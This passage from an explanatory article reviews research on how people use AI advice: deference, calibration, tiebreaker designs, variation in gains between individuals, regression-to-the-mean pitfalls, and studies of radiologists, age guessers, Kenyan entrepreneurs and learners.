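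Simplifying the predictions did not detectably change the fact-checkers' accuracy, which was 72.5% with three possible predictions and 72.3% with exact ones. They had useful evidence of their own and already gave the AI nearly the right weight, so there was less for simplification to correct. Simpler signals may still be easier to introduce, since more than half of the loan specialists preferred a yes-or-no signal or no AI at all to the full score. Those who chose the yes-or-no signal would give up over a third of their bonus for it.

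### Keeping the two judgements apart

Designers can also avoid asking people to weigh an AI's advice against their own judgement. For the radiologists, the best policy that Agarwal and colleagues found gives most cases either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who does not see its prediction. Even if missing a condition is extremely harmful, a radiologist takes part in only about half of the cases, and sees the AI's prediction in a minority of those. Compared with having radiologists read everything alone, such a policy could reduce mistakes and save about $4.90 of the roughly $10 that each reading costs. The fact-checking results suggest a similar division of cases. The two experiments disagree about why people misuse the predictions, but a policy that avoids the weighing works whichever explanation is right.

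Many organisations want a human behind every decision, so they can't let the AI decide alone, even when it is confident. Berger and colleagues propose that a person and an AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer breaks the tie. No one has to decide how far to trust the AI, and at least one human supports every final answer.

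The researchers compared this method with ordinary AI advice in their ten data sets. When the first person and the AI disagreed, the final answer was correct this often:

| | AI right (21% of all cases) | AI wrong (13% of all cases) |
|---|---|---|
| The person sees the AI's answer and decides | 34% | 80% |
| A second person decides independently | 71% | 47% |

People who received AI advice mostly kept their own answer, whether it was the AI that was right or wrong. A second person, who had no earlier answer to defend, sided with a correct AI twice as often. But they also sided with a wrong AI more than half the time, probably because some cases mislead both people and AI.

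The exchange was worthwhile because the AI was right more often than it was wrong. People disagreed with the AI in about 34 of every 100 cases. By the rates in the table, people with advice resolved about 17 or 18 of these disagreements correctly, and the tiebreaker resolved about 21. Berger and colleagues estimate the gain across all cases at 4.45 percentage points, and it was positive in every data set. But always siding with the AI would also have resolved about 21 of the 34 correctly, so on average the tiebreaker mainly recovered what the first person had lost by rejecting good advice.

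A tiebreaker costs money, and 22% to 49% of cases needed one, depending on the data set. The researchers also calculated the results by pairing answers that people had given alone. People might take less care over a case if they know that someone else may settle it.

The method also depends on how good people are at the task without the AI. In one data set, people had to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI was right 87% of the time and people working alone were right 51% of the time, so a tiebreaker on that task is little better than a coin toss. People could have done as well or better by accepting more of the AI's advice.

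## What does the spread of results among people working with AI show?

Most of the results so far are averages, but people using the same AI can score very differently. In the age-guessing experiment, only about 6% of people working alone were as accurate as the AI, compared with about 32% of people who could see its guesses. The other 68% would have scored higher by taking the AI's answer for every photograph.

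The AI also brought people's results closer together. In Caplin and colleagues' study, the interquartile range (the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles) fell 34%, from 5.84 percentage points without the AI to 3.86 with it.

Those two ranges describe predicted accuracy. The researchers used a regression to predict each participant's accuracy with and without the AI from their ability and personal calibration. The predictions leave out luck. They also leave out every other difference between people, such as willingness to take advice, so they probably vary less than people's true accuracy does.

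The paper's standard errors show how much the actual scores varied. The standard error of a group's average is the standard deviation of its scores (a measure of how far they typically lie from the average) divided by the square root of the number of people. For the 239 people who worked alone, the standard error was 0.48 points, so the standard deviation was 0.48 × √239, or about 7.4 points. The same calculation gives about 6.4 points for the 493 people with the AI. Actual scores therefore also varied less among people with the AI, but only by about 14%.

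### Different uses of the same guesses

Everyone who had the AI in a given session saw the same guesses on the same 80 photographs. If they had all copied every guess, they would all have had the same score, regardless of luck. The spread in their scores therefore shows that people gave different answers after seeing the same guesses.

The spread of results does not prove that people treated the AI differently. Suppose two people each average their own probability with the AI's, which is 60%. If one person's own answer is 70% and the other's is 30%, they end at 65% and 45%, on opposite sides of the cut-off, even though they gave the AI the same weight.

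Equal scores can also hide very different behaviour. Imagine one person who nearly always follows the AI and another who relies more on their own judgement:

| | Right when the AI is right | Right when the AI is wrong | Overall, if the AI is right 76% of the time | Overall, if the AI is right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly always follows | 95% | 10% | 74.6% | 86.5% |
| Relies more on own judgement | 80% | 58% | 74.7% | 77.8% |

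The two people's scores would be almost indistinguishable with the AI from the age-guessing experiment, but nearly nine points apart with a more accurate AI.

Researchers can separate deference from judgement by comparing each person's answers when the AI is right with their answers when it is wrong. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) makes this comparison using older data on 1,621 people, some of whom had received an AI's advice on the sentiment of texts or on logic questions. The standard deviation between people, in log-odds, was 0.73 to 0.90 for overall judgement and 0.45 to 0.73 for deference, depending on the task. In some tasks, people differed nearly as much in how far they deferred to the AI as they did in judgement.

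### What a change in spread implies about gains

A person's accuracy with the AI is their accuracy alone plus their gain from AI. How far someone is from the group's average with the AI is therefore the sum of two distances, one for accuracy alone (a) and one for the gain (g). Squaring the sum gives a² + g² + 2ag. Averaging over everyone turns the squares into variances, which are squared standard deviations, and the product ag into a covariance:

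Var(with AI) = Var(alone) + Var(gain) + 2 Cov(alone, gain)

The covariance is positive if people who are better alone tend to gain more, and negative if they tend to gain less.

If everyone gains the same amount, the last two terms are zero and the spread stays the same. A change in the spread of true accuracy therefore means that gains were unequal. But an unchanged spread doesn't mean that gains were equal, because the last two terms can cancel out. Two people are enough to show this:

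| | Person A | Person B | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 60% | 70% | 65% | 10 points |
| With AI, equal gains | 67% | 77% | 72% | 10 points |
| With AI, unequal gains | 77% | 67% | 72% | 10 points |

Both rows with AI have the same average and the same gap, but in the first, both people gain 7 points, while in the second, A gains 17 and B loses 3.

In the formula, the variance can fall only if the covariance is negative, because Var(gain) cannot be negative. *Decomposing Treatment Effect Variation* (2016) credits this observation to Raudenbush and Bloom (2015). In the age-guessing experiment, it means that people who would have done worse alone gained more on average, though some strong performers may still have gained a lot and some weak ones nothing.

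AI can also increase the spread of results. In *ComplLLM* (2026), people made decisions about conversations using signals found by a language model. Without the signals, participants' accuracy differed little, with a standard deviation of 0.10 in log-odds. Their gains from the most useful type of signal had a standard deviation of 0.46. Even if the weakest participants had gained the most, they would have overtaken the others by more than they had trailed them, so on these estimates the standard deviation with the signals must have been at least 0.36.

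### How unequal could the gains have been?

The spreads with and without AI put limits on how much gains can vary. Since the gain is the difference between accuracy with AI and accuracy alone,

Var(gain) = Var(alone) + Var(with AI) − 2 × correlation × SD(alone) × SD(with AI)

where SD is the standard deviation and the correlation is between people's accuracy alone and with AI. The variance of gains is smallest when the correlation is 1 and largest when it is −1. Substituting those values gives

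difference between the two SDs ≤ SD(gain) ≤ sum of the two SDs

Medical researchers face the same problem when they ask whether a drug helps some patients more than others, because each patient in a trial usually gets either the drug or the placebo. *Can the potential benefit of individualizing treatment be assessed using trial summary statistics alone?* (2022) proves that both limits can be reached for any pair of averages and standard deviations, so narrowing them requires more information.

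For a rough illustration, treat the predicted accuracies in the age-guessing experiment as normally distributed. A normal distribution's interquartile range is about 1.35 standard deviations, so ranges of 5.84 and 3.86 correspond to standard deviations of about 4.3 and 2.9 points. The standard deviation of gains could then be anything from about 1.5 to 7.2 points. With an average gain of 6.9 points, the possibilities include:

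| Correlation between accuracy alone and with AI | SD of gains | Share of people the AI makes less accurate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 points | almost nobody |
| 0.5 | 3.8 points | 3% |
| 0 | 5.2 points | 9% |
| −1 | 7.2 points | 17% |

The same two spreads could come from an AI that helps nearly everyone or from one that harms one person in six. The last row is implausible because the people who did best alone would have to do worst with the AI. In the experiment, people who were more accurate without the AI on one set of photographs were also more accurate with it on another. A correlation of zero or more would rule out anything above 5.2 points, but the remaining range is still wide.

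Even if researchers knew every score in both groups, they could still only set limits on the individual effects. *Bounds on the Distribution of a Sum of Two Random Variables* (2024) works out those limits from the two complete distributions. To learn more, researchers need to know how the same people perform with and without AI.

### How much of the spread is luck?

Someone who is right 72% of the time in the long run will rarely get exactly 72% of 80 photographs right. The standard error of such a score is

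√(0.72 × 0.28 / 80) ≈ 0.05

or about 5 percentage points. This is an upper limit, because it assumes that every photograph is equally hard. If the person had a 95% chance on half of the photographs and a 49% chance on the other half, the average would still be 72%, but the standard error would be 4.3 points. Easy photographs leave less room for luck.

Luck therefore accounts for a large part of the differences in scores. For people with the AI, the variance of the scores was about 41 (6.4²), and luck could account for up to 25 of that. For people working alone, it could account for up to 28 of 55. After subtracting these amounts, the standard deviation of true accuracy is about 4.0 points with the AI and 5.2 without it. Luck contributed about the same amount to both groups, so it does not explain why scores varied less with the AI.

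Some of the 68% who scored below the AI must have done so through bad luck. But chance probably put more people above the AI than below it, because most people's true accuracy was lower than the AI's. If true accuracy and luck are both normally distributed, and the effect of luck is as large as it can be, about 8 in 100 participants scored below the AI through bad luck and 17 in 100 scored above it through good luck. About 77% would then do worse than the AI in the long run. By the same reasoning, only 1% or 2% of people working alone were really as accurate as the AI, rather than 6%.

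Luck is an even bigger problem for measuring one person's gain, because it affects both scores. The standard error of the difference between a score on 80 photographs with the AI and one on 80 without it is up to

√(5.0² + 5.3²) ≈ 7.3 points

The standard error of each participant's measured gain is larger than the average gain of 6.9 points. Even if the AI had improved everyone's accuracy by exactly 6.9 points, about one participant in six would by chance have scored lower with it than without it. Reducing the standard error to 2 points would require each participant to judge more than 1,000 photographs with the AI and as many without it.

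### Regression to the mean

Luck can also create a false impression that weaker people gain more. Suppose that 100 people judge some photographs alone and then judge them again with a useless AI. Many of the people with the lowest first scores will have been unlucky. Their luck will be average the second time, so their scores will tend to rise, while the scores of people who were lucky at first will tend to fall. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. These scores could make it look as if the AI had helped the weaker people and made the stronger ones worse.

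The mistake comes from using the same score twice. Bad luck in the score without AI makes a person look less able, and it also makes the gain look larger, because researchers calculate the gain by subtracting that score. Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, derived the size of the error. In terms of accuracy, the estimated change in gain for each extra point of ability is

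(Cov(true ability, true gain) − Var(luck)) / (Var(true ability) + Var(luck))

If the AI helps everyone equally, the covariance is zero and the result should be zero. But the formula gives −Var(luck) divided by the total variance of the scores. With the variances from the age-guessing experiment, that could be as low as −28/55, or about −0.5. At that value, a person who scored 10 points above average without the AI would appear to gain 5 points less than average from using it, even though it helped everyone equally.

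Yu and colleagues showed how much this matters with data on 140 of the radiologists from the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues. When they measured skill and gain on the same patients, radiologists with larger errors appeared to gain more from the AI. Each extra point of error without the AI went with 0.31 points more improvement, a result that chance would almost never produce. When they measured skill and gain on different patients, the relationship was no longer statistically significant. Yu and colleagues call the first result a "hallucinated" correlation.

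A recent study of children's storytelling faces the same difficulty. *Floor Raiser or Ceiling Limiter?* (2026) compared the quality of stories that 38 children made with and without generative AI. The correlation between a child's score without AI and the gain from AI was −0.73, which looks like strong evidence that AI helps weaker storytellers most. But two sets of completely unrelated scores with the same spread would give a correlation of about −0.71, since

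correlation = −1/√2 ≈ −0.71

A correlation of this size could mean that the AI removed real differences between the children, or that one story is a poor measure of a child's skill. The researchers warn about this and, as a check, used some raters' scores to measure skill and other raters' scores to measure the gain. This removes errors by individual raters, but a child who had an off day would still look both unskilled and greatly helped by the AI, because all the raters judged the same story.

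Researchers therefore have to measure ability and the gain from AI on different questions. Caplin and colleagues measured ability on the 80 photographs that participants saw only without the AI's guess, and estimated the AI's effect on the other 80. Radiologists read fewer cases, so for each patient, *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* measures a radiologist's ability on all of that radiologist's other patients.

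Measuring ability and gain on different questions removes the false relationship, but it can make a true one look too weak. Someone's ability score still includes luck, and luck on one set of photographs doesn't predict the gain on another. In the appendix, Caplin and colleagues corrected for this by randomly dividing the 80 ability photographs into halves and using each person's score on one half to correct their score on the other. They repeated the division 10,000 times. The correction more than doubled the estimated relationship between ability and gain but made the estimate much less precise.

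### Direct estimates of individual gains

Although nobody can measure one person's gain precisely from a few dozen questions, researchers can estimate how much gains vary across a group. Measured gains vary because true gains differ and because of luck:

Var(measured gains) = Var(true gains) + Var(luck)

Researchers can estimate how much luck adds to the variance in measured gains from how much each person's answers vary from case to case. Subtracting that amount leaves the variance of the true gains. Yu and colleagues then moved each radiologist's measured gain towards the group's average, with less precise measurements moved further. For example, if luck and true differences contribute equally to the variance, the best estimate is halfway between the measured gain and the average.

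Although the AI barely changed radiologists' average error, its estimated effect on individual radiologists ranged from a 1.3-point increase in error to a 1.4-point reduction on a scale from 0 to 100. It reduced average error by 0.47 points among the half of radiologists who benefited more and increased it by 0.36 points among the other half. These differences are meaningful because the interquartile range of radiologists' errors without AI was only about 2 points. The AI therefore made some radiologists more accurate and probably made others less accurate.

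Riedl and Weidmann made a similar estimate for chatbots, using data from an earlier experiment in which 667 people answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Each person answered three questions alone and then nine with a chatbot, either GPT-4o or the weaker Llama-3.1-8B. In their statistical model, the chance of a right answer depends on the question's difficulty and the person's skill, which can differ between working alone and working with AI. Different people answered the same questions with and without a chatbot, so the model can separate each person's gain from the difficulty of the questions they got.

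The variance of skill fell from 1.39 when people worked alone to 0.58 when they worked with AI, which Riedl and Weidmann report as a 59% reduction in the gap between people. Because variance is a squared quantity, the fall in standard deviation, about 35%, is a better figure to compare with the age-guessing experiment, where the interquartile range of predicted accuracy fell by 34%. Part of the reduction comes from the format, because people who already get most multiple-choice questions right have little room to improve.

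This experiment also provides the correlation that the age-guessing figures lack. Riedl and Weidmann estimate it at 0.34, so people who did well alone tended to do well with AI, but with many exceptions. The variance of gains is then

1.39 + 0.58 − 2 × 0.34 × √(1.39 × 0.58) ≈ 1.36

and their standard deviation is about 1.2 in log-odds. The paper's own checks put it higher, at 1.45 to 1.57. The two results do not fit together, since a standard deviation of 1.55 with these variances would require a negative correlation. Both are nevertheless well inside the limits of 0.4 and 1.9 that the variances alone would allow, and both are large. A difference of 1.2 in log-odds is the difference between being right 50% and 77% of the time.

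Riedl and Weidmann report that none of the 667 participants had a clearly negative expected gain with either chatbot. But each participant gave only three answers alone and nine with AI, which is too few to identify such a person. The typical uncertainty about one person's skill when working alone was larger than the standard deviation of that skill across all participants. The model's estimates are also consistent with some people doing worse with AI. Participants improved by an average of 0.80 in log-odds on questions the chatbot could not solve alone and by 1.40 on those it could. If gains are normally distributed with an average of 1.1 and a standard deviation of 1.2, nearly one person in five does worse with the chatbot than without it.

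## Who gains more from an AI's advice?

Some people gain a great deal from an AI's advice, while others gain nothing or lose. Caplin and colleagues tested whether ability (accuracy without the AI) and personal calibration (how well average confidence matches that accuracy) predict the size of the gain. In the age-guessing experiment, less able people gained more, and among equally able people, those with better personal calibration gained more. The same pattern was weaker among radiologists. Among small businesses in Kenya, the pattern for ability was reversed, as an AI adviser hurt weak businesses and may have helped strong ones.

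### Ability and calibration in the age-guessing experiment

Caplin and colleagues fitted an equation of this form to the scores of all 732 participants:

accuracy = a + b × ability + c × calibration + AI × (d + e × ability + f × calibration)

"AI" is 1 for people who saw the guesses and 0 for people who did not, so the part in brackets is the gain from AI. Both traits are in standard deviations from the average and were measured on photographs that everyone judged without a guess.

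The group with the AI was 6.9 percentage points more accurate than the group without it. According to the equation, the gain was 2.2 points smaller for each standard deviation of ability and 1.4 points larger for each standard deviation of calibration. Chance is unlikely to explain either result. The estimates imply these accuracies for people one standard deviation above or below average on each trait:

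| Ability | Personal calibration | Without AI | Gain | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Good | 62.2% | 9.7 points | 71.9% |
| Low | Poor | 61.8% | 7.0 points | 68.8% |
| High | Good | 70.1% | 5.4 points | 75.5% |
| High | Poor | 69.8% | 2.7 points | 72.4% |

People with low ability who knew it became nearly 10 percentage points more accurate with the AI's advice. They almost caught up with people of high ability and poor calibration, who had been more than 7 points ahead without the AI. Even the most accurate of the four groups scored slightly below the AI's own accuracy of 76%.

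The four gains average 6.2 points rather than 6.9. The AI group was also more accurate on the photographs without an AI guess, by about a fifth of a standard deviation, and the equation adjusts for this difference. The difference may have been due to chance, or the AI's guesses may have taught people something about judging faces, since three of the four blocks without guesses came after the first block with them.

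Participants also solved 14 pattern puzzles from a standard intelligence test. People with lower puzzle scores gained more from the AI, even among those with the same measured ability and calibration. This association disappeared when the researchers corrected the ability and calibration scores for luck, so the puzzle scores probably reflected differences in ability that the uncorrected scores did not.

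Calibration could have predicted gains for the same reason, since it comes from the same answers as the ability score. But it did not predict the accuracy of people who never saw the AI, as it would have if it were only another measure of ability. The estimate for them was 0.2 points per standard deviation, well within the range of chance.

After correcting for luck, Caplin and colleagues estimate in their online appendix that the gain from AI advice is 4.8 points smaller for each additional standard deviation of ability and 1.8 points larger for each additional standard deviation of calibration. The data are compatible with a decrease of about 0.7 to 9 points for ability and an increase of 0.2 to 3.5 points for calibration.

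The ability estimate more than doubled partly because its unit changed. The correction uses scores on 40 photographs instead of 80, and those scores vary more, so one standard deviation is a larger difference in score. The share of an able person's advantage that the AI removes is easier to compare, and it is about half by either method. In the original estimates, a standard deviation of ability is worth 4.0 points without the AI and 1.8 with it, a fall of 55%. In the corrected estimates, it is worth 11.2 points without the AI and 6.4 with it, a fall of 43%.

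### What overconfidence costs

Most people in this experiment were overconfident when working alone, so poor calibration here mostly means overconfidence. Too few people were underconfident for Caplin and colleagues to tell whether underconfidence reduces the gain from the AI's advice as much as overconfidence does.

The appendix shows where overconfident people lost out. On photographs that the AI got right, the gain from seeing its guess was 2.5 points smaller for someone whose overconfidence was one standard deviation above average. On photographs that the AI got wrong, the loss was 1.9 points smaller for the same person. (The 1.9 could be due to chance, because the AI was wrong on only a quarter of the photographs.)

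This is what one would expect of people who give their own evidence too much weight. They hold on to their answers more often, whether or not the AI is right. Because the AI was right 76% of the time, the habit cost more than it saved:

(0.76 × −2.52) + (0.24 × 1.93) ≈ −1.5 points

For an overconfident person, personal calibration is accuracy minus confidence, so among such people who are equally accurate, the less confident are better calibrated. The result could mean that knowing one's limits helps a person use advice, or that less confident people differ in some other way, such as being more open to advice in general. The experiment cannot separate these explanations because the researchers randomly assigned the AI but not people's confidence.

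### A simulation of perfect calibration

Less able participants also tended to be worse calibrated, so many of those with the most to gain from the AI gained less than they could have. Caplin and colleagues simulated what would happen if everyone were perfectly calibrated. They re-estimated the equation, set the gap between confidence and accuracy to zero for every participant and left ability unchanged. The interquartile range of predicted accuracy, in percentage points, was:

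| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Participants' actual calibration | 5.84 | 3.86 |
| Perfect calibration | 5.80 | 2.30 |

Perfect calibration makes almost no difference when people work alone. Combined with the AI, it reduces the range by 61% from the original 5.84, while the AI alone reduces it by 34%.

The 2.30 figure is a projection based on comparing participants who already differed in calibration. Nobody became better calibrated during the experiment. If the well-calibrated participants gained more because they were open to advice, teaching others to state lower confidence would not produce the same gain. The simulation also assumes that every one-point reduction in the gap between confidence and accuracy produces the same gain.

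The slope of that line is also uncertain, as the data are compatible with a calibration effect from 0.3 to 2.4 points per standard deviation. At the low end, perfect calibration would narrow the range only a little further than the AI already does. People's actual scores would also vary more than these predicted ones.

Training can improve calibration, in some studies in less than an hour. Caplin and colleagues cite this research as a reason for optimism, since calibration may be easier to improve than skill. They leave open whether such training would help people work with AI.

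### Do the same traits matter for radiologists?

Judging ages requires no training, and experts may use advice differently. Among the radiologists Yu and colleagues studied, skill did not reliably predict who would gain from AI. This was true for all 15 findings together and, after correcting for multiple tests, for each finding separately.

Experience was no better at predicting which radiologists would gain more from AI. Yu and colleagues used years of practice, specialisation in chest radiology and previous use of AI tools to divide the radiologists into those likely to gain more and those likely to gain less. The group expected to gain more reduced its error by 0.07 points on a 100-point scale, while the other group reduced its error by 0.09.

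The accuracy of the AI's prediction made a much bigger difference. When the prediction was within 20 points of the expert panel's probability, seeing it reduced radiologists' error by 0.7 points on average. When it was more than 80 points off, which was rare, it increased their error by 17 points.

In *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, published in November 2026, the economist Daniel Martin added personal calibration, which Yu and colleagues had not examined. Martin used all 227 radiologists from the experiment and counted an answer as correct if the radiologist's probability and the panel's were on the same side of 50%. By that measure, radiologists were right 90.1% of the time without AI and 90.6% with it, an average gain of 0.52 percentage points. Agarwal and colleagues had found no average improvement in the radiologists' probabilities.

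Ability alone was weakly related to the gain, which was 0.34 points smaller for each standard deviation of ability. The p-value, the probability of seeing an association at least this strong if none existed, was 0.052, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. Calibration alone showed no association with the gain. When Martin analyzed both traits together, the gain was 0.69 points smaller per standard deviation of ability (p = 0.005) and 0.49 points larger per standard deviation of calibration (p = 0.026).

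Accuracy and calibration each matter more when the analysis includes both, partly because of how calibration is defined. If two overconfident radiologists are equally well calibrated but one is five points less accurate, that one must also be five points less confident. The joint analysis therefore compares radiologists who are less accurate and less confident with colleagues who are more of both. The first group can gain more from advice because they have more mistakes to correct and are less attached to their own answers. A hospital that knew only how accurate its radiologists were could predict their gains much less well than one that also knew their calibration.

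The estimated differences are small in absolute terms but large relative to the average gain:

| | Age guessing | Radiology |
|---|---|---|
| Average gain | 6.9 points | 0.5 points |
| Change in gain per standard deviation of ability | −2.2 | −0.7 |
| Change in gain per standard deviation of calibration | +1.4 | +0.5 |
| Gain with low ability and good calibration | 9.7 | about 1.7 |
| Gain with high ability and poor calibration | 2.7 | about −0.7 |

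The last row suggests that AI may make skilled but poorly calibrated radiologists slightly less accurate, whereas even the age guessers in that category became more accurate with AI.

### How robust is the radiology result?

The 227 radiologists took part in three versions of the experiment, and the results differ between them:

| Version | Radiologists | Ability | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
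| Different patients with and without AI | 159 | −0.75 (p = 0.061) | +0.48 (p = 0.174) |
| Same patients, in separate sessions | 33 | −0.41 (p = 0.004) | +0.15 (p = 0.302) |
| Same patients, always without AI first | 35 | −0.70 (p = 0.052) | +0.81 (p = 0.009) |

Calibration is most strongly associated with the gain in the last version, where radiologists saw the AI's predictions only on their second look at an X-ray. Their gain includes any improvement that a second look would have brought without the AI. The version with separate sessions avoids this problem and has the smallest estimate for calibration, but it had only 33 radiologists and is compatible with an effect of up to 0.44 points.

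Martin reports fifteen alternative analyses. In every one, less able radiologists tended to gain more, and the association was significant in twelve. Radiologists who were better calibrated, or less overconfident, also tended to gain more in every analysis, but this association was significant in only six. Some of the other nine analyses used fewer radiologists or fewer answers, which makes any association harder to detect, but three used the full data. One of these three gave each radiologist equal weight, which raised the p-value for calibration to 0.054. The other two replaced the calibration score with a different measure of how well confidence matches accuracy. Neither ability nor calibration was significantly associated with gains among the 140 radiologists Martin selected to approximate the sample used by Yu and colleagues, so the two studies do not contradict each other.

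Martin co-authored the age-guessing study whose result the analysis tests, and did not register the analysis in advance. The lack of registration matters when a result's significance depends on choices like these, because the analyst could see the data before making them. The radiology data therefore support the finding about ability fairly consistently, as long as the analysis accounts for confidence, but support the finding about calibration only weakly.

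### An AI adviser for small businesses in Kenya

In *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues report an experiment with 640 owners of small businesses in Kenya, such as farms, food sellers and clothes shops. In 2023, the researchers surveyed the owners three times about their revenue and profit. They then gave a randomly chosen half of the owners access to a business adviser on WhatsApp, built on OpenAI's GPT-4, and sent the other half links to business training guides. Four more surveys followed.

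The AI adviser had no detectable effect on average revenue and profit. But businesses performing below the median before the experiment did nearly 10% worse with the adviser than without it, while stronger businesses did about 15% better. Regression to the mean cannot explain this difference, because the researchers compared businesses with and without the adviser within each group.

The evidence that weak businesses lost is stronger than the evidence that strong businesses gained. If the adviser had no effect, a difference as large as the one found among weak businesses would occur less than 1% of the time, and a difference as large as the one found among strong businesses would occur about 7% of the time. The article's abstract therefore states only that strong businesses "may have benefited". *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, which the researchers wrote for managers in MIT Sloan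 Management Review, presents the 15% gain without that caution.

Strong and weak businesses used the adviser about equally often, asked similar questions and got similar advice. According to the researchers, the two groups differed in which advice they acted on. Everyone received generic suggestions, such as cutting prices or advertising more, and ideas suited to their particular business. Owners of weak businesses tended to act on the generic suggestions. Among the strong businesses, a cybercafe owner began renting out gaming accessories, and a car-wash owner sold cold drinks to waiting customers.

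The survey answers support part of this explanation. Among weak businesses, 41% of owners without the adviser mentioned discounts or advertising when they described recent changes, compared with about 53% of those with it. Among strong businesses, the share was 55% without the adviser and about 50% with it, a difference that could be chance. But owners of strong businesses without the adviser mentioned these strategies about as often as owners of weak businesses with it, so the strategies can't be harmful for every business. They may do more damage where profit margins are thin, but the experiment did not test that.

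Owners of strong businesses were more likely than owners of weak ones to use words from the AI adviser's suggestions when describing what they had changed. They also mentioned the adviser more often as something that had helped them make changes, so they did not succeed by ignoring it. If the researchers' explanation is right, they followed at least as much advice as the other owners but were better at choosing which advice to follow.

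### Does having to choose among suggestions explain the reversal?

People in the age-guessing experiment saw one guess per photograph, and it was usually right, so a participant with no talent for judging ages could do well by copying it. The Kenyan owners could not do this because Otis and colleagues had instructed the adviser to give three to five suggestions per answer. Suppose four suggestions would change a business's profit by −15%, −5%, +5% and +15%. An owner who recognises the best one gains 15%, and an owner who picks at random gains nothing on average. The researchers illustrate their explanation with a similar hypothetical example, but they did not measure the effect of each suggestion.

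Poor judgement alone would not produce a loss of nearly 10%, though, because owners in this example who cannot tell good suggestions from bad ones break even. Weak businesses would lose money only if the suggestions were harmful to them on average, or if the harmful ones were more tempting. The second explanation is plausible, since an owner can cut prices the same day without spending anything, while a new product takes money and planning.

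Less skilled people sometimes gain more from an AI's advice when choosing among options. In *Managing Intelligence* (2020), Gruber, Handel and colleagues studied about 800 agents who helped American retirees choose health insurance plans. Clients reached agents at random, so the researchers could compare agents' skill by the plans their clients chose. In 2015, the average client chose a plan that cost $1,260 more than the best one available, and the loss was twice as large with the worst fifth of agents as with the best fifth. By 2017, an AI tool showed agents how well each plan suited the client, and choices were $278 better on average. The best fifth of agents hardly improved, while the worst fifth improved so much that they gave better recommendations than the best had given without AI.

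The insurance tool scored every option for the particular client, so an agent with little skill could recommend the plan with the highest score. Agents kept giving as much weight as before to which doctors a plan covered, information the tool left out. Private information justifies this kind of selective overriding. The study compares two years, so other changes may have contributed to the improvement. All of its authors owned shares in Picwell, which made the tool and supplied the data.

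AI can also narrow gaps when the answer is open-ended. Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, asked 1,174 adults in Argentina to reply to an email from an imaginary boss. Participants had to work out from several documents what was wrong with a business and propose a solution. A randomly chosen group could use an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The researchers compared people who had completed more than half of a college or university course with people who had less education:

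| | Less education | More education |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from AI, in standard deviations | 1.24 | 0.83 |
| Lead of the more educated without AI | | 0.55 |
| Lead of the more educated with AI | | 0.14 |

The assistant removed three-quarters of the gap. The more educated participants tended to write more structured requests, which may explain part of what remained.

The Argentine task, diagnosing an imaginary company's problem, was fairly similar to advising a real business, but its documents contained everything needed for a good answer, so the assistant could write a reply that needed little correction. A shopkeeper in Kenya knew far more than GPT-4 about the shop's customers, competitors and cash, and had to judge each suggestion against that knowledge. The important factor may therefore be how much of the relevant information the AI lacks, rather than whether its advice is open-ended.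 If it lacks little, people can follow its advice without much skill, but if it lacks a lot, they need skill to know which advice to reject.

This explanation fits the three studies, but none of them tested it by varying how much the AI knew or how many suggestions it gave. The Kenyan businesses also differed in more than their owners' judgement. A business may be weak because of a bad location or a lack of savings, and these problems may also make it harder to carry out good advice or survive bad advice.

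### Mixed results within one occupation

In the wider research on AI, Agrawal and Gans also find that it has increased inequality in some settings and reduced it in others. Cruces and colleagues review a study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues that followed 5,172 customer-support workers who got an AI assistant. The workers resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. Less skilled workers improved by more than 30%, while the most experienced hardly changed.

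Even studies of the same occupation disagree. Three field experiments with a total of 4,867 software developers found larger gains among the less experienced, but an analysis of data on more than 160,000 developers found gains mainly among the experienced. This may be because the experiments counted completed tasks that employers had already defined, while developers in the larger data set also chose what to work on. The studies also differed in their tools and methods, so this explanation is only a guess.

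Some studies find no clear difference between what more and less skilled people gain. In *AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024), 991 people forecast quantities such as the number of commercial flights on a given day. People with either of two GPT-4 Turbo assistants were 24% to 28% more accurate than people with a weaker model that gave no forecasts. The researchers expected less skilled forecasters to gain more but found no consistent evidence of this. However, they measured skill with only a few short questions, so luck could have affected the skill scores enough to hide a real difference.

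### What happens when the AI is gone?

A person may do better with an AI without becoming better at the task. After the Argentine participants sent their replies, Cruces and colleagues removed the assistant and asked them questions about the same business problem. Less educated people who had used the assistant scored 0.17 standard deviations higher than those who had not, but still 0.20 standard deviations lower than more educated people who had also used it. The less educated users may have learned to reason better about such problems, or may only have remembered a good answer the assistant helped them write.

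In *The Impact of AI Usage and Informativeness on Skill Development*, Wu, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested 132 people on new puzzles in which they had to put six objects in the right order. Participants first worked alone, then some could accept a small penalty to get an AI's help, and finally everyone worked alone again. In one version, the AI revealed the correct positions of three of the six objects. Less able people asked for this help more often and sooner.

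In the final phase, among people who had received this help, the more able half placed 5.2 objects correctly per minute and the less able half placed 2.6. Among people who had never had an AI, the two halves placed 4.8 and 3.4. The gap was 2.6 objects per minute after using the AI and 1.5 without it. Each of these four groups had only about 20 people, so the difference could be due to chance.

Less able participants also rated their own ability higher when the AI was available. Wu and colleagues suggest that this misjudgement may have contributed to their weaker learning. If people do mistake the AI's help for their own skill, using it could worsen their personal calibration, and better calibration went with larger gains in the age-guessing experiment.
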